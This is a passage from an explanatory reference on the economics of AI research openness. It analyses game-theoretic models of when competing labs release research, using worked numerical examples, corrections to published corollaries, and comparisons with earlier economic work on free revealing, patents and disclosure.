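
Most people benefit from a discovery only when they can use it. Fist and colleagues warn that many of AI's benefits may come slowly, or not at all, under existing commercial incentives, for instance where an application would create a public good. A lab might publish a model that identifies an old, unpatented drug as a treatment for a rare disease. The lab's position improves on the day of publication, but patients gain nothing until somebody pays for a clinical trial, which no company has much reason to do.

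Total progress can still stand for social welfare when adoption is slow. If every release reached the public after the same five years, the delay would reduce all their values by the same proportion and leave their ranking unchanged. The ranking changes when some releases are adopted and others are not, which is likely if they differ in cost or in who has a motive to apply them.

The measure can also miss a benefit. Bostrom points out that openness could make people better off even if it slowed research slightly, because free software lets more of them use what already exists. A large slowdown would probably outweigh this benefit over time. But a sum over labs includes only the slowdown, unless it also covers hospitals, schools and small firms.

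Scientists also object that counting solved problems ignores the understanding they often want from a solution. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, and many mathematicians were disappointed because it didn't show them why the theorem was true. A count of results gives this proof the same weight as one that opens a new field. That is fine for an engineer who needs only the answer, but a science funder who hopes the proof will lead to others would do better to look at what later work builds on it.

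### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

In September 2026 the heads of several labs joined the disagreement about speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

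Both sides could be right. A slowdown that reduces danger may also keep out new competitors, and a lab's leader can sincerely want to reduce danger while benefiting from less competition. The statements are good evidence that people at the frontier no longer think more progress is always better, but poor evidence of how much it should slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows what such a judgement would involve. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, and the risk persists during a pause until safety catches up. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a lower rate β, so both gain when they advance together. In the simplest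 case the risk per year is a constant λ whenever capabilities are ahead. Two level firms that have just reached the safety limit then do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up. If joint racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety advances at half speed, pacing lowers their profit growth by five percentage points, and it is worthwhile for them when the risk of disaster is at least 5% a year. This calculation counts only the profits the firms would lose in a disaster. If harm to everyone else is also counted, a much lower risk justifies pacing. An analyst who measures total progress by adding up positions, and ignores the disaster, would favour racing at any level of risk.

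*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, describing a case where openness is good because it slows research. In its model, labs race for a prize, and their research raises a danger they all share. If every lab must publish its capability findings immediately, each has the same chance of winning whatever it contributes, so no lab has a reason to race for the prize. Each lab's research also moves the frontier for all of them, so each lab takes into account all of the danger its research adds. In an example with three labs, removing only the contest leaves research at 0.33%, while full publication lowers it to 0.06%, the level the labs would choose if they coordinated.

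The result depends on the strong assumptions that labs publish everything and that foreign labs can't exploit what domestic labs publish. The first is needed because research kept private gives labs a reason to speed up again. Real releases are far more partial. Still, the example shows that a release policy can lower total progress and raise welfare, so an analyst can't infer a policy's effect on welfare from its effect on progress.

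### When to count, discount or subtract

These objections don't require anyone to abandon total progress. They do require a few extra terms. For a release that changes total progress by ΔW, an analyst can write

net value = a × b × ΔW − Δp × L

Here b is the value to people of one unit of progress that they can fully use, and a is the share of that value they receive, which is lower when adoption is poor or the work only repeats what another lab knew. Δp is how much the release changes the probability of a catastrophe, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

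In this invented example, a unit of fully used progress is worth $1 billion and a catastrophe costs $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output.

| Release | ΔW | Share received | Added risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better speech recognition for small devices | 10 | 100% | None | $10 billion |
| Drug candidates that nobody has a reason to test | 12 | 30% | None | $3.6 billion |
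| Weights of a model skilled at designing pathogens | 20 | 100% | 1 in 2,000 | −$30 billion |

Ranking these releases by total progress puts them in exactly the wrong order. Total progress would work without adjustment for choosing between two speech recognition methods, because about the same share of the benefit reaches people and neither method adds any danger. If the options differ in that share, as the drug candidates do, the analyst should multiply each option's progress by its share before comparing them. If a release could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, the analyst should also subtract the expected harm, even when the probability looks tiny.

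Δp should include only the risk that the release itself adds. If another lab will publish the same weights next month, withholding them prevents little harm and releasing them adds little progress, so both terms shrink. An analyst who counts future generations should use a much larger L, which can turn a small positive value into a large negative one.

Often nobody can estimate Δp with any confidence. It is then easier to calculate the risk at which the release would break even and ask whether the true risk is likely to be higher. For the pathogen model, the break-even risk is $20 billion divided by $100 trillion, or 1 in 5,000. If informed forecasters give estimates both above and below that figure, as Clancy's two groups may well do with estimates a hundred times apart, it is unknown whether the release would do more good than harm, even if its contribution to progress has been measured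 precisely.

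## Working out what each lab will choose

The lab that holds the research decides whether to release it, whatever the release is worth to society. Mladenovic and colleagues use a game-theoretic model to predict that decision from how far along each lab is, what each would gain from outsiders by releasing its research, and how much the release would help each rival.

### The position formula and the opening rule

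Each lab i chooses an action aᵢ, which is 1 if it opens its research and 0 if it stays closed. Its final position is

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + (the sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over all other labs j)

Here dᵢ is the position lab i would reach if nobody opened, including progress from its own research. The community gain δᵢ counts only if lab i opens. Δⱼᵢ is what lab i gains when lab j opens.

A lab's payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival, the highest-placed of the other labs. If the others' choices are fixed, opening raises lab i's own position by exactly δᵢ. It may raise every rival's position too, but only the highest of them enters the payoff. The lab therefore opens when

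δᵢ ≥ (best rival's position if i opens) − (best rival's position if i stays closed)

If the two sides are equal, the lab is indifferent. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium when every lab's choice follows this rule.

Lab i gets the same benefit from other labs' open research whether or not it opens its own, so that benefit doesn't affect its choice. The game has no reciprocity, so no lab opens its research to get others to do the same.

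Opening can also change which rival is best. Suppose a lab's two rivals stand at 50 and 48, and its release would give the first 1 point and the second 5. The second rival would overtake the first, 53 to 51. The best rival's position would therefore rise by 3, from 50 to 53, although neither rival gained 3 points.

### A leader, a follower and a laggard

This example uses invented numbers for three labs.

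| Lab that opens | Starting position | Community gain | Gain to leader | Gain to follower | Gain to laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 4 | – | 8 | 15 |
| Follower | 95 | 4 | 3 | – | 12 |
| Laggard | 70 | 6 | 1 | 2 | – |

Suppose the follower and the laggard both open. The follower, the leader's strongest rival, then stands at 95 + 4 + 2 = 101, 3 points behind the leader. If the leader also opened, the follower would gain 8 points, reaching 109, while the leader would gain only 4. The leader would then be 1 point behind, so it stays closed.

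The follower's best rival is the leader. If the follower releases its research, it gains 4 points and lifts the leader by 3, from 101 to 104, so the follower opens. Its release also gives the laggard 12 points, but the laggard is too far behind to affect the follower's payoff. The laggard opens too, because its release gains it 6 points and lifts the leader by only 1.

| Lab | Choice | Final position |
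|---|---|---|
| Leader | Closed | 100 + 3 + 1 = 104 |
| Follower | Open | 95 + 4 + 2 = 101 |
| Laggard | Open | 70 + 6 + 12 = 88 |

Each lab's best choice is the same whatever the other two do. These choices are therefore the only equilibrium, whether the labs choose at the same time or in turn. The leader ends with a smaller lead than the 5 points it would have had if all three labs had stayed closed, but it cannot stop the other two from opening.

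Mladenovic and colleagues also offer a shortcut, Corollary 1, that avoids working out who the best rival will be. A lab should open if its community gain is greater than the most it gives any rival, and stay closed if its community gain is smaller than the least it gives any rival. The paper states this rule correctly in words, but the printed formula uses Δⱼᵢ, which the paper defines as what the lab *receives* from others. It should be Δᵢⱼ, as in Corollary 2. In the example, this error produces wrong answers for two labs. The printed formula implies that the leader should open, because it receives at most 3 from the others, less than its community gain of 4, and that the laggard should stay closed, because it receives at least 12. The corrected formula gives the right answer for both, but no answer for the follower, whose community gain of 4 lies between the least it gives a rival (3) and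 the most (12).

### Why labs that are behind open first

If every lab starts closed, the first to open would usually be one that is behind (Corollary 2), because a weak lab can teach the leaders little and still gain from outside contributions and a better reputation. In the example, the follower and the laggard both measure themselves against the leader, which would learn 3 points from the follower and 1 from the laggard. The leader measures itself against the follower, which would learn 8 points from the leader.

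With only two labs, a lab opens its research whenever its community gain is at least what it gives the other, whatever their starting positions. Position still matters indirectly, because a lab that is behind usually has fewer findings that are new to the leader. If the laggard in the example had found a training method worth 7 points to the leader, it would keep its research closed even though it is 30 points behind.

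Meta's recent conduct roughly fits the prediction. In October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, presents the release as a change of direction. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes the best American open models after that week as "behind but relevant". We can't tell from a single release whether Meta acted for the reasons in the game.

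### Opening part of the way

In a second version of the game, aᵢ can take any value between 0 and 1. A lab that opens half of its research gets half the community gain and gives each rival half of what a full release would. Opening a little more changes the lab's payoff in proportion to δᵢ minus what its current best rival gains. The lab keeps opening if this difference is positive and stays closed if it is negative, so most labs end up fully open or fully closed. The three labs in the example make the same choices as before.

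A lab stops partway when a different rival becomes its strongest. Suppose the lab whose rivals stand at 50 and 48, and would gain 1 and 5 from a full release, has a community gain of 3. At first the lab gains three times as fast as its strongest rival. When it is half open, both rivals stand at 50.5. Beyond that point, the second rival is ahead of the first and gains faster than the lab. The lab therefore opens exactly half of its research, which leaves it 1 point better off than either full release or secrecy.

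Mladenovic and colleagues prove that when partial release is allowed, there is always an equilibrium in which each lab picks a definite degree of openness. When labs must release everything or nothing, they guarantee only an equilibrium in which labs may have to choose at random, which is an odd way to model a company's release policy.

The weak point is that each lab makes a single choice about how openly to publish all its research, whereas some pieces of a real lab's research would help it more than they help rivals. Suppose the leader's research consists of a testing toolkit, with a community gain of 2 and a gain to the follower of 1, and a training method, with a community gain of 2 and a gain to the follower of 7. These add up to the community gain of 4 and the follower's gain of 8 in the example. If the leader has to treat both pieces the same way, it publishes nothing, but if it can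 choose between them, it publishes the toolkit.

Large companies seem to choose this way. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes major firms that release only lightweight or older weights. Such firms often keep their best optimisations and large-scale computing for their own paid services, so smaller users of the free model can't match them. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) looks at developers whose partly open models fall short of the threshold for "open source".

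### Finding the equilibrium with few labs or many

Three labs making all-or-nothing choices can produce eight combinations to check. Ten labs can produce 1,024, and each requires at most ten comparisons, so a laptop can check them all almost instantly.

Mladenovic and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether a game has any equilibrium in definite choices other than the one where every lab stays closed. Roughly, an efficient method for solving every large game would also give efficient solutions to a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The result concerns how the amount of computation grows as labs are added, so a handful of frontier labs can still be analysed, though it could matter for an analysis that included thousands of start-ups.

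The proof converts a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. In 3-SAT, each variable must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Some labs in the game represent variables, and a lab that opens its research sets its variable to true. The conversion only works if some labs' releases lower another lab's position. But the paper motivates the game with releases that help competitors, and the proof doesn't establish that the problem is still hard when no release lowers another lab's position.

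For bigger games, the paper provides a mixed-integer program, which standard optimisation software can solve. The main inequality in the all-or-nothing version is printed the wrong way round and needs to be reversed. In the three-lab example, the printed program gives an open leader and two closed rivals, whereas the equilibrium has a closed leader and two open rivals. Lemma 1 states the opening rule correctly.

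### Effort that responds and gains that overlap

In the example, the follower chooses to open, but opening scores only one point more than staying closed (4 against 3), so the follower is the lab most likely to change its choice when the assumptions change.

The game treats each lab's own research progress as fixed, but a release could slow it. If the follower loses sales by opening, and the lost revenue slows its research by 2 points, its net gain from opening is only 2 and it stays closed. But research effort needn't fall. Bostrom notes that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill needed to understand and use other people's results. Firms still have this reason to do research when those results are public.

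Timing can have a similar effect. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) models the community gain as arriving with a lab's next generation of models, after the lab has learned from the developers who adapted the current one. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness are less than half its immediate costs. If the follower values a later gain at 70% of an immediate one, its 4-point gain is worth 2.8 points. That is less than the 3 points that opening would immediately give the leader, so the follower stays closed.

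The game also assumes that gains are independent, so a release is worth the same whatever the other labs publish. Mladenovic and colleagues say this keeps the number of variables down. For ten labs, the game needs 100 figures for gains, but it would need 10,230 if every combination of releases could have its own effect.

There are two likely ways for this assumption to fail. Outsiders have limited time, so two open labs may have to share their attention. If the laggard's release halves the follower's community gain to 2, the follower stays closed. Releases may also overlap. If another lab has already published most of what the follower would learn from the leader, the leader's release might give the follower only 3 points instead of 8. The leader would then open, since its community gain of 4 is larger.

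Leaks have the same effect as overlap. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) cites Edwin Mansfield's study of 100 American firms, which found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. On that evidence, a firm is choosing between revealing its secret now and having it leak soon afterwards. The evidence is from 1985 and doesn't cover AI, but the same principle applies to AI labs. The gain to others should include only what rivals would not soon have learned anyway.

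### What labs know about each other

The game assumes that every lab knows all the positions and gains. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption in future work, and note that public commitments by labs could then affect the outcome. The assumption is particularly doubtful for positions. In the *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* model, a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag, to reflect the gap between what AI firms have released and what they hold privately.

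A small suspicion that a rival has a hidden model can be enough to prevent a release. Suppose the follower suspects that the laggard has an unreleased model that puts it at 95 instead of 70. The laggard would then reach 101 through its own opening, and the follower's release would take it to 113, so the follower's best rival would rise by 12 points instead of 3. If p is the probability that the hidden model exists, the average rise is 3 + 9p. This exceeds the follower's community gain of 4 when p is above 1/9, so the follower stops publishing at roughly an 11% chance.

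What a lab knows also depends on when it decides. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that labs in this game choose while still developing an AI system, whereas its own model covers release after development. A lab that decides after development can test the finished system first and may have seen what its rivals launched in the meantime.

### Caring about more than the lead

The payoff formula values every point of lead equally, which fits poorly with a winner-take-all race. Suppose the leader in the example started at 120. With the other two labs open, it would finish 23 points ahead if it stayed closed and 19 ahead if it opened. Under the formula, it would stay closed, although it would win comfortably either way. If only first place mattered, even a small side benefit of opening, such as easier recruitment, would be enough reason to open.

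A lab may also value progress for its own sake, or for the income it brings. One way to allow for this is to subtract only a fraction r of the best rival's position. Setting r = 1 gives the original game, and r = 0 describes a lab that doesn't care about its rivals. The leader then opens if 4 ≥ 8r, or r ≤ 1/2, while the follower and the laggard open for any r up to 1. The leader's choice therefore depends on how strong the rivalry is, which the 2026 game fixes at r = 1.

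Revenue gives a lab different reasons to open. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer sets its price and openness to earn money now and to keep a business customer later. A customer who has used the model has a reason to stay, but knowledge from an open model helps a new competitor attract that customer. In the last period the paper considers, the developer faces no later competition, so it opens as much as it can, because a more open model is cheaper to adapt and the customer uses it more.

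### The older theory of free revealing

Well before the AI race, economists were asking why firms give away inventions. Harhoff and colleagues studied firms that invent a process for their own use and then tell everyone about it, including direct rivals. Their model has two such firms and a manufacturer that can improve the invention and sell it to both. Each firm's payoff is its own gain minus a fraction r of its rival's gain, where r is the same as above.

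Suppose an invention is worth 10 to its inventor if kept secret. The manufacturer's version would be worth 20 and cost 2.5 to adopt. Because the inventor designed the invention for its own factory, the rival gets only 30% of the value, or 6. Even with r = 1, where firms care only about their lead, the inventor gets 20 − 2.5 − 6 = 11.5 by revealing, which is more than 10. If the invention suited both firms equally well, the inventor would get −2.5 by revealing. The rule has the same form as in the 2026 game. It compares a community gain of 7.5 with the rival's gain, which is 6 in the first case and 20 in the second. Unlike the 2026 game, the older model derives these gains from how much others can improve the invention and how closely it fits its inventor.

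When each firm has an invention, both can be driven to reveal theirs even though both would prefer secrecy. The table uses the same values and adoption cost, with r = 0.8. An invention is worth 70% as much to the other firm, and if both reveal, the manufacturer combines them into a product that gives each firm 85% of the full value. A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps its secret | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
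| **A keeps its secret** | 2, 2 | −4.5, 6.3 |
| **A reveals** | 6.3, −4.5 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Each firm does better by revealing, whether or not the other does, because the manufacturer would otherwise build the product around the rival's needs. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms reveal and get 0.9, although both would get 2 if neither revealed. AI labs could face a similar dilemma if the first open model becomes the standard for everyone else's tools. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* quotes one company's argument that when others build on its software, it can more easily bring innovations into its own products.

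Harhoff and colleagues also describe a case in which the leader, IBM, shared what it knew. IBM was the first to make chips with copper instead of aluminium connections, and it needed new equipment to produce them at scale. Suppliers would develop such expensive machines only if they could sell them to the whole industry, so IBM gradually shared information about its process. A study by Kwanghui Lim, which Harhoff and colleagues quote, found that this was feasible only because IBM had already established its lead. Without that lead, a competitor might have used the information to reach the market first. The 2026 game can explain the release if cheaper equipment gave IBM a large enough gain. It cannot explain why IBM needed a safe lead first, because every point of lead is worth the same in the game.

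In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue that for a software company to release its code, the release must raise profits on something else the company sells by enough to make up for what the code itself could have earned. They compare this to giving away razors to sell blades. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats American labs' open-weight releases as the same strategy closed software companies used to profit from open source.

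A lab that opens its work may get little help from outsiders. When Netscape opened part of its browser code in 1998 as the Mozilla project, outside developers made only about two dozen postings in the first year. Lerner and Tirole attribute this mainly to the code, whose parts were too entangled to work on separately. They add that developers distrusted the initial licence, which would have let Netscape use their work in a proprietary product. To gain much from outsiders, a lab may first have to reorganise its code and give up some control.

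Lerner and Tirole think the temptation to release is especially strong when a company is too small to compete or is "lagging behind the leader", because it has little profit left to lose. Mladenovic and colleagues also predict that a laggard will open, but because its research does little for the leader. The predictions differ for a laggard that has nothing else to sell. It fails Lerner and Tirole's first condition, but in Mladenovic and colleagues' 2026 game it still opens if outsiders improve its research enough. The predictions also differ for a leader with a large cloud business, which might profit from giving its model away even if the follower caught up.

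## Comparing the labs' choices with the social best

In the three-lab example, the leader keeps its research closed while the follower and the laggard open theirs. Judging that outcome requires comparing its total progress with the total under other choices, and the position formula is enough to calculate these totals.

### What each release adds to the total

A release enters the sum of positions several times, once as a community gain to the lab that makes it and once as a gain to each other lab. If we group these terms by the lab that opens, total progress becomes

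W = (the sum of all starting positions dᵢ) + (the sum of sᵢ over the labs that open)

where

sᵢ = δᵢ + (the sum of Δᵢⱼ over all other labs j)

Here sᵢ is what lab i's release adds to total progress, and Δᵢⱼ is what lab j gains from it. Because the model treats gains as independent, sᵢ doesn't depend on what the other labs do, so an analyst can find the social best one lab at a time. A lab should open if its sᵢ is positive and stay closed if it is negative. If it is zero, the choice makes no difference. This method takes only addition, even with thousands of labs, though finding an equilibrium among that many may be very hard.

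If no gain is negative, no sᵢ is negative either, so total progress is highest when every lab opens. Each lab's position is then at least as high as it would be under any other set of choices. So the leading lab's position is also at its highest, as is any other measure that never falls when a lab moves forward. The choice of measure affects only how much progress is lost to secrecy.

The starting positions in the example were 100, 95 and 70, which add up to 265. The three releases would add these amounts:

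| Lab that opens | Community gain | Gains to others | Added to total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4 | 8 + 15 = 23 | 27 |
| Follower | 4 | 3 + 12 = 15 | 19 |
| Laggard | 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 9 |

| Labs' choices | Leader | Follower | Laggard | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All closed | 100 | 95 | 70 | 265 |
| Equilibrium (leader closed, others open) | 104 | 101 | 88 | 293 |
| All open | 108 | 109 | 103 | 320 |

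The labs' choices add 28 of the 55 points that sharing could add. The other 27 are lost because the leader keeps its research secret. Releasing it would lower the leader's payoff by 4.

Most of those 27 points come from other labs catching up. If the leader released its research, the most advanced lab would stand at 109 instead of 104, a gain of only 5 points. Someone who cares mainly about advancing the frontier should therefore be much less troubled by the leader's secrecy than someone who wants many labs to be able to use what is known.

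The follower chose to open by only a narrow margin, but if it switched to secrecy, total progress would fall from 293 to 274.

### The error in the published welfare result

Mladenovic and colleagues make the same comparison in Corollary 3, which they state without proof. According to the corollary, an equilibrium maximises total progress if and only if each lab opens when its community gain is at least the resulting rise in its best rival's position, and stays closed otherwise. But this condition is the same opening rule that makes a set of choices an equilibrium. Every equilibrium satisfies it, apart from ties, so the corollary implies that labs acting in their own interest always produce the most progress possible.

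A race between two labs refutes this. Suppose both start at 10, and each has a community gain of 1 and would give its rival 3 by opening. Opening lowers a lab's payoff by 3 − 1 = 2 whatever its rival does, so both stay closed. They satisfy the published condition because 1 is less than 3. Total progress is 20, but if both opened, each would gain 1 + 3 = 4 points and the total would be 28. The equilibrium is therefore 8 points below the social best.

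The mistake is in the sign of a rival's gain, which the condition subtracts although total progress adds it.

The paper also gives a simpler condition that it calls sufficient. Under this condition, a lab opens if its community gain is at least the largest gain to a rival, and stays closed if its community gain is at most that amount. The formula has the same swapped subscripts as Corollary 1. Correcting them doesn't make the condition sufficient, because the two labs in the counterexample are identical and so still satisfy it. The paper's theorems about when equilibria exist and how to compute them don't rely on Corollary 3.

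The correct statement is that an equilibrium maximises total progress if and only if

- every lab with sᵢ > 0 opens, and
- every lab with sᵢ < 0 stays closed.

When no gain is negative, the second requirement never applies, and the equilibrium reaches the social best only if every lab with a positive gain opens. Each of those labs must therefore be willing to open when the others do.

By the corrected shortcut from Corollary 1, the social best is the only equilibrium if every lab's community gain is larger than the most it gives any single rival. A lab that fails this condition can still open, as the follower does.

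Even when a lab can release part of its research, it may still release less than is best for society. Total progress rises in a straight line as a lab opens more, so if a release adds anything, the social best is to open fully. In the earlier case of a lab that stopped halfway, the community gain was 3 and the gains to its rivals were 1 and 5, so a full release would add 9 to total progress, while the half release adds 4.5.

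### Who loses when labs stay closed

The two-lab counterexample looks like the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this reference, but its labs have nothing to gain from an agreement to open. In the prisoner's dilemma, both labs did better if both opened. In the counterexample, they tie whether both open or both stay closed, and each gets a payoff of zero either way. The 8 missing points of progress matter only to people outside the race, such as patients and customers who would have benefited.

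With three labs, the leader's interests conflict with the others'. If every lab opened, the follower's payoff would rise from −3 to 1 and the laggard's from −16 to −6, while the leader's would fall from 3 to −1. The follower and the laggard would therefore support a rule that made everyone open. The rule would help them mainly by taking away the leader's advantage, so their support wouldn't show that they cared about science. The leader's opposition wouldn't show that the rule was bad for progress, either.

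### The two parts of the private-social gap

A release is worth sᵢ to society, if society values total progress. To the lab, it is worth the community gain minus the rise in its best rival's position, which we can call the loss of lead. Subtracting one from the other gives

private-social gap = (gains to others) + (loss of lead)

The first part is the benefit that other labs receive without paying, and the second exists because the lab is in a race. This table shows the formula's result for each lab when the other two make their equilibrium choices.

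| Lab | Worth to society | Worth to the lab | Unpaid gains to others | Loss of lead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 27 | −4 | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| Follower | 19 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Laggard | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The follower's 8-point gain from the leader's release appears in both parts of the leader's gap, because society counts it as a benefit and the leader as a loss.

A wide gap doesn't always lead to a bad decision. The follower's gap is 18 points, yet it opens, as society would want. The decision is bad when release has positive value for society but negative value for the lab. The community gain doesn't affect the gap, because the lab and society value it equally, but it can change the lab's decision. If the leader's community gain rose from 4 to 9, its gap would still be 31, but it would now open.

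In this model, a lab never stays closed solely because it isn't paid for the gains to others. A lab that didn't care about its lead would open for any positive community gain, because losing some of that lead is the only drawback to publishing. In practice, a lab that publishes also has to document its code and answer users' questions. If this work set the leader back by 5 points, it would refuse to open for a community gain of 4 even if it didn't care about its lead. The release would still have added 22 points to total progress.

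Research spending has a similar gap between private and social returns, but rivalry has the opposite effect on it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018), an earlier version of the study of listed American firms, breaks down its estimates of a 14% private return and a 58% social return. About 3.5 percentage points of the private return come from the firm's own extra output. The other 10 come from business it takes from competitors, assuming that half of the competitors' loss in market value reflects lower output. The social return excludes those 10 points but adds 54 for what other firms learn.

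Rivalry gives a firm an extra reason to do research, which partly closes the gap between private and social returns. But once the firm has a result, rivalry gives it a reason to keep that result secret, which widens the gap. The ratio of social to private returns on research, about four to one in this study, therefore can't be used to estimate the ratio for releases. A lab could spend about the right amount on research and still publish far too little.

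The example also suggests that the labs most willing to open are the ones whose releases add least. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013), which introduced the method that Lucking and colleagues use, found that smaller firms' research had lower social returns because those firms worked more in technological niches. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns research spending rather than releases, and a small firm isn't necessarily behind in its field.

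### How strong the conflict is

Computer scientists often divide the social best by the total at the worst equilibrium, and call this ratio the price of anarchy. The three-lab example has only one equilibrium, and the ratio is 320 ÷ 293, or about 1.09. If every lab had started 1,000 points further on, the labs would make the same choices and their total would still be 27 points below the social best, but the ratio would be 3,320 ÷ 3,293, or about 1.01. Scientific progress has no natural zero, so the ratio is of little use here.

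*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It is the smallest fraction α of social welfare that must be added to each player's payoff for a social best to become an equilibrium. The paper defines social welfare as the sum of payoffs, so for the AI race we have to substitute total progress. The size of α depends on how much a player would gain by abandoning the social best, divided by how much society would lose.

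If all three labs are open, the leader would gain 4 points by closing and society would lose 27. The other two labs already prefer to open, so the selfishness level is 4 ÷ 27, or about 15%. The leader would open if it valued a point of total progress at least 15% as much as a point of lead. In the two-lab counterexample, a lab that closes gains 2 points and society loses 4, so the level is 50%. Fewer points are at stake, but the labs would have to care much more about total progress before they opened.

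With more labs, society loses more progress when they all stay closed, but it is also easier to get them to open. Suppose ten labs start level, and each lab's opening produces a community gain of 1 and a gain of 3 for each rival. Opening still reduces a lab's lead by 2 points, but it now adds 1 + (9 × 3) = 28 to total progress. The selfishness level falls to about 7%, while the progress that the labs miss by staying closed grows from 8 to 280.

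Apt and Schäfer derive a similar formula for the prisoner's dilemma, in which the level also falls as players join. In a public goods game where a fixed return is divided among the players, they find that the level rises. Research is non-rival, so it fits the prisoner's dilemma better, unless open labs have to share the attention of outside developers.

### When interests match and when they don't

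Comparing a release's value to the lab with its value to society gives four cases. The first two rows below show the laggard and the leader from the example. The other two use invented numbers for a release that sets another lab back.

| Case | Community gain | Effect on best rival | Effect on third lab | Worth to the lab | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interests match: the lab opens | 6 | +1 | +2 | 5 | 9 |
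| Too closed | 4 | +8 | +15 | −4 | 27 |
| Interests match: the lab stays closed | 1 | +3 | −9 | −2 | −5 |
| Too open | 1 | −5 | 0 | 6 | −4 |

In the last case, the lab is more eager to publish because publication hurts its rival. This can happen in a pure race, where setting a rival back by 5 points is worth as much to a lab as gaining 5 points itself. But this doesn't explain how publishing research could set a rival back.

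A release can reduce others' progress by persuading a rival to give up. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) explains why the leader in a patent race might publish some of its findings before it applies for a patent. Patent examiners compare each application with what the public already knows, so publication can reduce the value of the patent still to be won. It also shows other firms how far behind they are. Either effect may lead a rival to abandon the race. If a lab's release teaches a rival 5 points' worth but leads it to cancel research worth 12 points, the gain to others is −7 points.

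A laggard may also publish to prevent the leader from patenting an invention that both have been working on. Lichtman and colleagues thought this would rarely succeed, largely because American law favoured the first firm to invent. Since 2013 it has favoured the first to file, which weakens that objection. Lichtman and colleagues also point out that the laggard might privately agree not to publish in return for a cheap licence, in which case the public would learn nothing from the laggard.

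A release can discourage research even without patents. *Some like it free* argues that an innovator may give technology to rivals so that they wait and imitate it instead of innovating themselves. The rivals may even prefer a limit on what they can copy for free. If a strong open-weight model led another lab to stop training its own, that lab's immediate gain could hide a later loss. Social welfare in such cases depends on more than total progress, because a rival that quits may also save money it would have spent duplicating the leader's work.

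Evidence from patent announcements suggests that whether disclosure discourages a rival depends on how similar the two firms' projects are. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model a leader that can announce a pending patent without revealing how the invention works. If the follower is working on something different, the announcement can deter it from investing. If the projects are very similar, the follower learns from the leader's success that its own approach is likely to work, so it invests, and the leader would have done better to stay silent. In press releases by American firms, they found more announcements where research was less similar, as the model predicts, and where one firm's expansion leads its competitor to cut back.

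This evidence concerns only the signal that a release sends, because an announcement without technical details is not an open release. Frontier labs mostly build similar kinds of model, and a rival's success may well encourage them. Deterrence is therefore a weaker reason for openness among these labs than in industries where firms pursue very different technologies.

A lab can also publish too soon. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) compare when competing firms patent inventions with when patenting would be best for society. Firms that may leave the field put too little weight on what later researchers would learn, so they wait too long. But a firm that fears a rival will patent first may stop developing its invention too early. When Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted their model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, the second effect was larger.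 The best research period was 43% longer than the one firms chose, and the inventions firms patented had 62% of the social value of the best ones. The fear of a rival's patent doesn't apply directly to a lab that publishes without patenting, though the lab may similarly fear losing credit for a discovery.

Sharing can do harm even when nobody intends it and everyone works as hard as before. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) simulates researchers choosing between an established method that works half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works slightly more often. They use whichever method they currently think is better and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone sees the same unlucky run of results, they may all drop the new method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it was better.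 When researchers hear from fewer colleagues, the community learns more slowly but is more often right, because some researchers are more likely to keep using the new method long enough to correct the mistake.

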